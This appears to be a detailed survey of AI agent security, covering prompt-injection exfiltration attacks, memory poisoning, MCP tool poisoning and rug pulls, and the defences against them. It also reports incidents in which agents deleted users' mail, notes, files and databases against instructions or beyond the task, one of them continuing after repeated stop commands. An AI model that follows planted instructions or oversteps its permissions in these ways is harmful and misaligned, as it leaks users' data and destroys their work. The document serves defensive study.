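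Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of some Copilot contexts, which limits the texts that Copilot can process together. It also reportedly began to strip the overlooked kind of link from incoming material, which closes one route for leaking data. Neither change ended the problem for good. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) mentioned a new attack in which a secret input made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password.

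### Atlassian Rovo and the tool that stayed on

Atlassian's Rovo is an agent that works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which holds shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that the firm reported to Atlassian on 23 May 2026.

In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide to managing a task backlog, of the kind people find online, and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence to do this. An instruction hidden in the guide then made it add the contents of tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's site and open that URL. Rovo did not ask for approval, and a user who returned to the chat later saw only the suggested ticket updates.

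The data left through a tool for opening web addresses. The tool accepted addresses that the agent had just composed, the same weakness that CodeIntegrity had exploited in Notion's search tool the previous September. An administrator could not stop the attack by turning off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting removed only the search and left the tool for opening results available.

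Rovo had much weaker barriers than Copilot, where Aim had to find a gap in each of several filters. But PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with a file that a user had to upload, while EchoLeak needed just an email. PromptArmor says the planted text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connector. That is plausible, since outsiders write support tickets and Rovo searches them, and it would let an outsider attack remotely, as in EchoLeak.

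Atlassian acknowledged the report, but Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published more than two months later. Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 August, in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, that a separate Rovo flaw called RovoBlast had been fixed. In that flaw, a crafted link made the assistant leak company data.

### A memory planted in ChatGPT

These attacks work only when the assistant reads the poisoned document. Many assistants also keep memories, which are short statements about the user that the software saves in one conversation and loads into later ones. An attacker who gets a sentence saved as a memory can influence later conversations without the assistant reading the document again.

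Johann Rehberger showed this with ChatGPT in 2024, nine months before EchoLeak became public. His Embrace The Red post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that starts when a user of the macOS app asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website. Text on the site makes ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an instruction to add an image, which can be invisible, to every future reply, with the conversation in the image's address. When the user opens a new chat about something else, ChatGPT loads the memory and follows it, and the app requests the image. From then on, the attacker receives everything the user types and everything ChatGPT answers.

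Rehberger had already used prompt injection to take data out of a working consumer product before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was largely considered theoretical until then is too strong. EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to point the assistant at the malicious text.

Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a website could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. Anthropic's bug programme at first treated his report on Claude similarly in 2025. In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a full demonstration that included the data leak, and OpenAI fixed it in September.

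The fix closed the image route in the Mac app, but a website could still write to the user's memory. Rehberger advised people to review their saved memories regularly and delete any that looked wrong, but this would miss planted memories that looked plausible.

### How often planted memories take effect

A planted memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, later retrieves it, and then acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

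The saving stage used 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs the goal was to change how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and in the other 200 it was to change what an agent does with its tools. One language model wrote and revised a reusable attack text while another criticised the failures. The attacker could not see the user's memories or take part in later conversations.

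When the assistant controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of conversational cases and 91.5% of agent cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. A cruder attack that hid the goal in a fake user review worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of conversational cases, so the high rates depend on the attacker refining the text. Rates were mostly lower when a separate program decided what to save.

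The researchers tested the later stages in new conversations without the poisoned document, using memories they had planted among harmless ones. In the agent cases, the memory software retrieved the planted memory for 94 to 98% of requests on a related subject, but only 13 to 18% of unrelated requests. Once a related request had brought the memory into context, the agent acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

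The lowest of these rates, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, was still 60%. The model was good at refusing a suspicious request inside a document, but much worse at doubting the same content once it was stored in the user's memory. This fits the view that these models judge a text by how it looks, because a saved preference looks legitimate whoever wrote it.

Across all three stages combined, attacks on agents succeeded in 3 to 66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones. The low end shows how much refusing to save a false memory can reduce the attack's success. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the attack works outside the laboratory, but it is not a general success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

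As a user's memory store fills up over months of use, a planted entry competes for retrieval with more and more harmless ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through 155 sequences of tasks and five open-source memory systems. When some of the sequences were run with about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the attacker's goal appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. Even so, agents using Memora carried out the goal at least once in 45% of these runs, while agents using Letta never did. A full memory therefore makes each task safer, but over enough tasks the planted entry may still be retrieved.

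Whether planted text is stored is also a poor measure of the danger. In shorter runs without that history, Graphiti stored the planted text in 98% of cases but returned it for only a third of later tasks, because its search returns brief facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the instruction was intact in the store but missing from every fact the search returned.

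When an agent acted on the planted text, the record of that session could become a new memory containing the same instruction. With the refined attack text, 63% of the sessions in which A-MEM returned planted material included at least one of these later copies. A user who deletes the original memory may therefore leave the later copies in place.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that readily saving and retrieving memories makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. An assistant that remembers little is safer, but people turn memory on so they don't have to repeat themselves.

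### How a clipped page becomes the owner's own words

Text can become trusted without any command to save it. Suppose a user clips a web article on organising household papers, and the clipping software saves it as a note with the web address at the top. Most of the advice is sensible, but one tip is to upload a copy of every scanned document to an archive service that the article's author controls.

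On Friday the user asks an agent to turn the week's clippings into one short note called "Paperwork routine". The fourth of the note's six lines says to upload a copy of each scan to the archive service. The agent leaves out the web address, which has no obvious place in a summary of household tips. The notes application records the user's account as the author because the agent writes through that account.

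Two months later, the user scans a tax return and asks the agent to "file this the usual way". Retrieval ranks "Paperwork routine" first because it is short and closely matches the request. The original article may not be in the top ten results. The agent uploads the tax return because the routine is described in a note in the user's own folder, under the user's name.

The failure happened on Friday, when the agent treated a stranger's advice as the user's own habit. The clipper had recorded the source, the summary was accurate, and retrieval found the relevant note. A classifier would have had little to detect, since neither the article nor the note addresses an AI. If the agent had asked for approval, the user would have seen an action that matched their own written routine.

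*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss, meaning the removal of information about where a text came from, who contributed it or how it was derived. The survey adds that checking the text's wording at retrieval cannot recover information removed earlier. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports the same loss in compaction, the automatic shortening of long conversations.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with an attacker. In its example, a web page tells readers to resume a certain workflow, and the memory software saves this as the user's own workflow. In one set of 96 attacks, a small open model rewrote outside text as apparent user history 99% of the time, but the harmful action followed in only 8%. Counting only harmful actions would make this memory look fairly safe and miss the mislabelling.

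The label marking a claim as unverified can also be lost with no attacker present. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave language models notes that claimed someone had authorised an action and marked the claim as unverified. Ordinary summaries dropped that label in 10 to 13% of cases, and models that compressed the notes for memory dropped it in 36 to 90%. When Hu passed notes through a summariser and a memory compressor to a third model that approved or refused risky actions, approvals rose from at most 5% to between 57 and 81%. Most of these models are small and open, so the rates probably overstate the problem in the best current assistants, but the models' tendency to keep a claim without its label is still informative.

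### Delimiters

The easiest remedy is to put markers around outside text and tell the model never to follow instructions inside them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for Copilot, but they ran no experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it by wrapping each document in markers for untrusted content and adding a strict reminder not to form memories from it. They then let the attacker rewrite the attack with knowledge of the defence. The table gives the share of conversational cases in which each model saved the false memory.

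| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Delimiters, attack rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

For four of the six models, this is a large improvement with almost no drawback. It barely protects the other two, and a developer would have to test a model to know which group it belongs to. Instructions without markers were less stable. A carefully optimised warning held Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rewritten attack brought it back to 64.6%.

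The rates also depended on how the application presented documents and memory tools to the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Some of the risk therefore comes from context assembly, which a developer can change without waiting for a better model.

Delimiters cannot help with the tax return, however. They mark the article while the agent reads it on Friday, but the agent's summary is a new note without delimiters, so it enters later contexts as the user's own text.

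### Separate stores

Another option is to keep outside text separate. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into tiers of trust and answering each question from a single tier, which is internal by default and external only when the user asks. A private user could do something similar by keeping their own notes in one folder and clippings, shared files and mail from strangers in another.

Keeping the tiers separate would have stopped EchoLeak, because the stranger's email and the private files would never have been in the same context. This defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the assistant can no longer answer many ordinary questions, such as whether a supplier's latest offer fits the user's budget, unless the user deliberately mixes the tiers. Nobody has measured this loss of usefulness for Copilot.

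Separation also fails if the agent can write across the boundary. In the example, the agent read the clippings and wrote to the user's own notes. The rule must also cover output, so a note made from clippings belongs with the clippings, even when the user asked for it and likes it. Over time, the outside folder would collect most of what the agent writes, and the user would have to read those notes and move them across by hand.

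### Source labels

A label that stays attached to each piece of text would allow finer distinctions than two folders. How well it works depends heavily on who writes the label and what reads it.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice when several web pages all repeat one unreliable source. GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 such cases correctly when asked directly, but its written summaries often failed to convey that judgment. When the next step received only the summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary cut this to 3.

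Correct verdicts worked even better in a fixed form, either a separate data field or a standard sentence. With verdicts in this form, four cheaper OpenAI models accepted none of 400 weakly sourced claims and all 384 well-sourced ones. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever made the original mistake. The tests also didn't include an attacker trying to get around the labels.

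Labels in free text do much worse. When Hu replaced the weak summariser with a better one, the wording about verification survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the final model still approved 43 to 48% of risky actions. Xu and colleagues had models write readable notes about the source into each memory. In a set of 30 attacks, 97% succeeded with these notes and 87% without them. A model that reads "according to a website" next to a useful instruction may still follow the instruction.

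Xu and colleagues therefore moved the label out of the text. In their design, the platform records where each memory came from in fields that the model cannot edit, and ordinary software checks those fields before a tool call. A memory built from several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one:

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(source) : the claim rests on that source }

The ranking puts unknown and external text lowest, followed by the output of trusted tools and the user's history, with things the user has confirmed and system rules at the top. Text from the web can support a search, but sending, buying, deleting or changing a password requires the user's confirmation for that same target. In the example, the note "Paperwork routine" would still rank as a web page, so the software would stop the upload and ask the user.

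In tests of the gate, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, and nearly all the actions that users had confirmed went ahead. The first result follows largely from the rule itself, which forbids such actions whenever the labels are right. The second is more useful, because a version of the gate without source records also stopped every attack but blocked all the confirmed actions in several tests. *MemLineage* (2026), a related design that tracks which memories descend from untrusted text, also stopped every attack on three modelled workloads. Both designs carry labels from one session to the next, unlike CaMeL, which separates data from control within a single task.

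Attackers can then target the labels themselves. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. An attacker can also succeed by persuading the user to confirm the upload. In the example, the user might easily do so, because the request would cite a note they believe they wrote. To prevent this, the confirmation prompt would have to show that the line came from a website.

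Old notes are a harder problem because someone who connects an agent to ten years of notes starts with almost no source records. The design treats a memory without a source record as unknown, which is safe but blocks some legitimate actions. With 20% of the records missing, only 81% of legitimate actions went through.

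## Deleted mail and lecture notes: harm without an attacker

An agent can destroy its owner's mail or notes without any prompt injection. In three cases from 2026, a user gave an agent an ordinary chore and the agent deleted material the user wanted to keep. All three accounts rest mainly on the users' own social media posts.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini and giving it instructions from her phone through a chat app. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

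The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and the screenshot of her chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one, labelled "Nuclear option", to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

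Sources disagree about how much email Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 were deleted, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told a conference the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

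The best-supported figure for the number of emails affected is "hundreds", which comes from the agent itself. It admitted to Yue that it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. A model's description of its past actions is less reliable than a log, but the other numbers come from sources further from the event. Yue may have been able to recover much of the mail, because archiving only moves a message out of the inbox and mail services normally keep trashed messages for a while.

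### How compaction can drop a rule

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Agents need compaction because everything they read stays in the context, which has a size limit. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens and the user's request, including the rule about waiting, takes up 40 of them. After the agent reads 300 emails of about 600 tokens each, the mail alone fills 180,000 tokens, and the software running the agent has to make room. It has a language model summarize the older part of the conversation in perhaps 2,000 tokens, then replaces that part with the summary. From then on, the model choosing the next action receives the summary instead of the user's original request.

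The summary might accurately record that the user wants the inbox cleaned up, that newsletters and old notifications can go, and that mail from family and the bank should stay, but leave out the condition that the agent must wait. Such a rule is easy to lose because the user gave it once, in a few words, and it has not yet affected anything, since the agent has only been reading. Hu found a similar loss when models compressed notes that were marked as unverified.

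The user may get no sign that this has happened. The Daily Star mentions OpenClaw users who complained of losing days of context to silent compaction. Yue also got no warning from weeks of good results on her test inbox, which was too small to fill the context. She had tested the agent only while her rule was still in the context, which she later called a "rookie mistake".

Compaction is a plausible cause, but Yue did not establish it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have led the agent to act. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This reply does not rule out that the rule was lost, because her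 question had just restated it and the model could have agreed without having any other record of it.

### Why the stop messages failed

Losing the original rule does not explain why the agent kept going after three new messages telling it to stop. An agent program may hold a new message in a queue until the current run ends, so the model does not receive it in time. Or it may add the message to the context at the next step, where the model can still carry on with its plan. The published chat does not show which happened.

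With a proper stop control, the program recognises the command and ends the run without involving the model. OpenClaw apparently had such a control. PC Gamer quotes an X user who told Yue that the single word "stop" aborts the current task, and that she would have to repeat it if several tasks were queued. Two of Yue's messages contained the word, but both also contained other words. If the X user was right, the emergency stop worked only for people who knew the exact command, a problem that a button on the phone's screen would avoid.

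Even a good stop control works only if someone is watching and has enough time to use it. Yue had at least three minutes. Of the users in the other two cases, one was at lunch and one had less than two minutes.

### William Baude's lecture notes

William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and then went to lunch. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), which is based on Baude's post on X of 5 November 2026, he returned to a message from Claude saying that it had deleted the final syllabus for his autumn 2026 course and his constitutional law lecture notes from 2023. Claude had also found one wrong page reference but had not finished the corrections.

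The message said the files could not be restored, according to the translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). Claude still suggested trying Dropbox, and Baude recovered everything from there. He published the story as a warning.

Little is known about how the deletion happened. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that neither the Claude model nor the interface involved is public. Claude might have misread the request, a file tool might have had a bug, or the permissions might have been broader than Baude intended. It is also unclear which folders Claude could open and whether compaction played any part. Claude attributed the loss to "my own carelessness" in an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, but that does not identify a cause.

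The published facts imply that Claude's access allowed it to delete files unrelated to the task. Baude was out and did not approve the deletion when it happened, so either he had given permission in advance or the setup did not require his approval.

Unlike Yue, Baude is not reported to have given Claude any rule about deletion. Few people making a request about page numbers would think to tell an agent not to delete their syllabus. An agent with broad access can make many mistakes that its user doesn't foresee and so doesn't forbid.

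### 48,000 files behind a directory link

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit about a far larger loss. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents the story as the developer's own account, and Cross adds that nobody has independently verified it.

The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Its instructions were to copy the files, make and test the repairs in the copy, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and these pointed to the developer's live files.

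According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, Claude Code wrote its own cleanup script, which treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. In 103 seconds it removed about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 belonged to the live project.

The agent seems to have misjudged which files its script would reach. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had lost the instruction to leave the originals alone. A personal notes folder can also contain such links, for example when someone links a shared folder into it to make everything searchable in one place.

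A small mistake in a delete command can have similar effects without any links. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code added an extra path to the end of a command that was supposed to delete three project folders. That path stood for the user's entire home folder, and the command deleted most of the files on the user's Mac.

### Instructions and permissions

An instruction prevents a deletion only if it is still in the context when the model chooses its next action, the model gives it priority over finishing the job, and the model correctly identifies which files the action will affect. Yue's instruction had probably dropped out of the context. The developer's may have been there throughout, but it could not prevent the deletion once the model had misunderstood the folders.

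The mail service or operating system stores and enforces permissions outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove them. They also still apply when the agent misreads a link. If the developer had run Claude Code under a Windows account with no right to change the live files, Windows would have blocked the deletions even though the script reached those files through the test copy.

Read-only access would have been enough for Yue's task. She wanted suggestions about what to delete, and an agent needs only to read mail to make them. The worst result would then have been a bad list. The drawback is that she would afterwards have had to delete the messages herself or give the agent more access to do it.

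Baude's task was harder to restrict because Claude had to change a file. Permission to edit only the old lecture notes would have protected the syllabus and the 2023 notes, but not the old notes themselves, since a program allowed to rewrite a document can also empty it. Cross argues that telling an agent not to touch a file is a weaker guarantee than withholding access.

An intermediate option is to save the rule in a memory file. OpenClaw did this after the incident, recording Yue's rule that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, the file's contents effectively survive compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose. But the model still has to apply the rule correctly, and the agent can edit the file, as it did when it added the rule. Its promise to Yue that "It won't happen again" therefore gave her little assurance.

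Permissions also fail when they are too broad. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the founder of the software company PocketOS under the name lifeof_jer, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting provider. The agent's safety rules did not stop it, and the provider accepted the request. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had violated.

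### Recovering deleted files

Baude got his notes back because Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers. Other users' copies were useless, usually because the agent's command had destroyed or bypassed them.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to remove temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes Claude's explanation that its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder".

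He could not recover the photos from the Mac's Trash because Claude had deleted them through the terminal, which bypasses it, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that iCloud had already synchronised the deletion and that he had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and this brought the photos back.

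| Lost material | Copy | What happened to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Baude's syllabus and notes | Version history at Dropbox | It survived, and Baude restored everything |
| Davidov's family photos | Trash folder on the Mac | It was empty, because the terminal command bypassed it |
| Davidov's family photos | Deleted files kept by iCloud Drive | They survived, and Davidov restored the photos |
| The developer's 48,218 files | Git history on the same disk | The script destroyed it |
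| PocketOS's database | Volume-level backups at the hosting provider | The same request deleted them |
| Alexey Grigorev's website records | Database snapshots in his cloud account | Claude Code deleted them, but Amazon's support staff helped restore the data |

A trash folder helps only when deleted items are moved to it. It is therefore useful for an agent that works through a mail or notes connector whose delete function moves items to the trash, but much less useful for one that runs commands on a computer. Synchronisation is not a backup either, because it copies each deletion to every device.

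Version history is better, provided the agent can't reach it. Programmers use Git to record every change to their files, but the developer's copy of that record was on the disk the script was clearing. Afterwards, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

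Snapshots, which record the state of a disk or database at one moment, have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude Code wiped 2.5 years of records and the recovery snapshots while Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud. The snapshots were separate copies, but the agent had access to them too. A snapshot protects against an agent only if deleting it requires a login or key that the agent does not have.

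The same caution applies to Dropbox and iCloud. An agent that works on a synchronised folder can delete the files in it but normally has no control over the provider's history. If the user also lets it use a browser logged in to the account, it may be able to erase deleted files permanently.

Recovery also depends on the owner noticing the damage in time. Baude and Davidov learned of the deletions quickly because Claude reported them. An owner gets no such warning about a wrong page number or a badly merged note, and may find the error only after the provider has discarded the older version.

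### Why recovery cannot undo a leak

Restoring a deleted file from a trash folder, version history or snapshot undoes the loss, but none of these can remove the copy that someone else holds after a leak. A user can make a leaked password or access key useless by changing or cancelling it, but there is no equivalent fix for a leaked diary or medical letter.

Messages that an agent sends by mistake are hard to take back, whether or not an attacker was involved. The software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Daily Star. Restoring his phone from a backup would not have removed those messages from other people's phones.

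Deletion and sending therefore call for different safeguards. If the files have a version history that the agent cannot reach, the owner can let the agent reorganise them freely and repair the occasional mistake. A safeguard on sending has to work before anything is sent.

### The case for letting agents work alone

These cases do not show that a person should approve every step. People use agents largely so that they don't have to watch. Baude could go to lunch while the agent checked page references, which is slow, dull work that he did not want to do himself. Ahmed notes that OpenClaw's website lists clearing the user's inbox first among its services. Approving several hundred messages one at a time would take nearly as long as sorting them by hand, and people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them.

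Yue's instruction was a reasonable compromise. The agent would read everything on its own and propose one list of messages to delete, which she would check before it deleted any. But only the model enforced the wait for her approval. An ordinary program could hold the approved list and delete exactly those messages, so that a later summary could neither remove the approval requirement nor add to the list.

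The published incidents also don't show how often agents fail. Yue's post reached close to 10 million views, but people rarely write about an inbox that an agent sorted correctly. Even in these incidents, Yue had weeks of success before the failure, and ten of the developer's eleven jobs caused no trouble. Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the tasks people give to agents, including the uneventful ones.

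Still, a low failure rate per task would not make a backup unnecessary. Suppose that one task in 10,000 ends in a serious deletion and that a user gives an agent ten tasks a day, or 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 0.31

or about 31%. If each task saves five minutes, the same user gains roughly 300 hours over the year. With a version history that the agent cannot touch, a 31% chance of spending an afternoon on recovery is a small price for that. Without one, the user is risking years of notes or photos. And if the mistake is a private file sent to a stranger, the saved hours do nothing to get it back.

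## MCP servers that give the model instructions

The agents that deleted mail and notes had misread or lost their owners' instructions. A connector can also bring in an attacker's instructions through its tool descriptions or the results it returns.

In April and May 2025, Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, demonstrated attacks through malicious MCP servers and through legitimate servers that delivered text written by an outside attacker. The two kinds of attack need different safeguards.

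### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description. The researchers built a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular AI code editor. The tool's description instructed the model to read two private files before using the tool and to pass their contents as an extra input. One file listed the user's other MCP servers, often with their credentials, and the second contained a key for logging in to other computers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent sent the contents of both files to the malicious server. The user had to confirm the call, but the confirmation dialog did not show the full input.

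Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server can influence the model without anyone using its tools, because the host loads the tool descriptions into the model's context before any call. An approval step for tool calls comes too late to keep that text out.

### A fact-of-the-day tool that redirected WhatsApp messages

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user's agent was connected to an ordinary WhatsApp server, which could list chats and send messages, and to an attacker's server, which offered a random fact of the day.

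The user approved the fact tool while its description was harmless. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description with instructions to address every message sent through the WhatsApp server to the attacker's number and add the latest list of chats to the text. When the agent next sent a message for the user, the attacker received it along with the chats. Invariant says the attacker obtained the user's entire chat history, but the agent could only send what it had already loaded into its context.

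A "rug pull" is a change to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. "Tool shadowing" is the use of one tool's description to alter how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant used shadowing to make Cursor send a user's emails to an attacker, even when the user specified a different recipient.

The agent never had to call the fact tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have stopped the attack, which needed only the tool's description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the attacker was the recipient of the message.

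The user had to confirm the message before it was sent, but the dialog showed only a phone number for the recipient and "Hi" for the text. The stolen chats were further to the right, out of view, and the dialog had no visible scroll bar. If it had shown the whole message and the recipient's name from the address book, a careful user would have had a fair chance of noticing.

Invariant recommends a simple remedy for the rug pull. The client can store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each description the user approves, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. This works even if the server doesn't announce the change, because the client must receive the new description before the model can. It doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, or if the server changes its code but keeps the same description.

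Schneider adds in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at any time. A local server normally changes only when the user installs an update, but few people check what an update contains.

### The same attack through an honest server

Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the message entered its context as part of a tool result, and the agent leaked the phone numbers of recent contacts.

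This attack was harder because the original wording failed, and the researchers had to make the message look like part of the WhatsApp server's own data. They suggest that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, but they did not test this. If they are right, someone who runs a server has an advantage over a stranger who sends a message, although the stranger needs only the user's phone number.

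### The GitHub issue that exposed private projects

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository and read its "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the project.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) connected GitHub's official MCP server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. On a public Pac-Man project, the researchers filed an issue asking for more information about the project's author from the author's other repositories. The user then asked Claude to look at the project's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, opened the user's private repositories, and put what it found into a public pull request, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

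Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack would therefore work on users who had turned off the approval prompts or who approved calls without reading them.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison says the GitHub MCP server combined the lethal trifecta in a single server because it could read private data, read issues written by strangers and publish pull requests.

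Invariant says that GitHub's server code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a patch. That is true of the injection, but narrower permissions could have prevented the damage. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the user had given the GitHub server blanket access to public and private repositories. If the credential had covered only the Pac-Man project, Claude would have had nothing private to publish.

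Invariant considers such fixed limits too rigid. It recommends allowing an agent only one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from comparing two projects at a user's request.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials and block any it found. The scan protects data that software can recognise by its format, so it would probably not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad.

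| | Malicious server | Honest server with hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the instruction | Whoever runs the server | Anyone who can send a message or file an issue |
| Route into the context | Usually a tool description, before any call | A tool result, after a call |
| Vetting the server before installation | Helps until the server changes | Does not help |
| Storing hashes of approved descriptions | Detects a rug pull | Does not help |
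| Limiting what trusted connectors can read and send | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

### What the specification requires

MCP's security rules matter because so many developers use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits for building with MCP are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. The table summarises the main security rules and the choices they leave open.

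| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | No approval step | A person can refuse a call and see its inputs | What the prompt looks like and how long an approval lasts |
| Changes to the tool list | No new approval | The server notifies clients that subscribe to changes | Whether to ask the user again |
| Tool annotations | Clients distrust them unless the server is trusted | | Which servers to trust |
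| Access tokens | Servers accept only tokens issued for them | Begin with few scopes and add more when needed | Much of how tokens expire and how users revoke them |
| One-click installation of a local server | The client shows the full command and gets approval | The client runs the server in a sandbox | How strict the sandbox is |

Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version, recommended that a person should be able to refuse tool calls, and this is still not a requirement. Model Context Protocol (2025) states a broader principle that hosts must get explicit consent before they expose a user's data to a server. But the NSA notes that the documentation states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

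The rule on annotations does not cover a tool's main description, where the WhatsApp attack put its instructions. A host can treat that description as untrusted, but the model still has to read it because it explains when to use the tool. Proposals for labels that mark trust and sensitivity are still drafts, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers list how annotations relate to security among their open questions.

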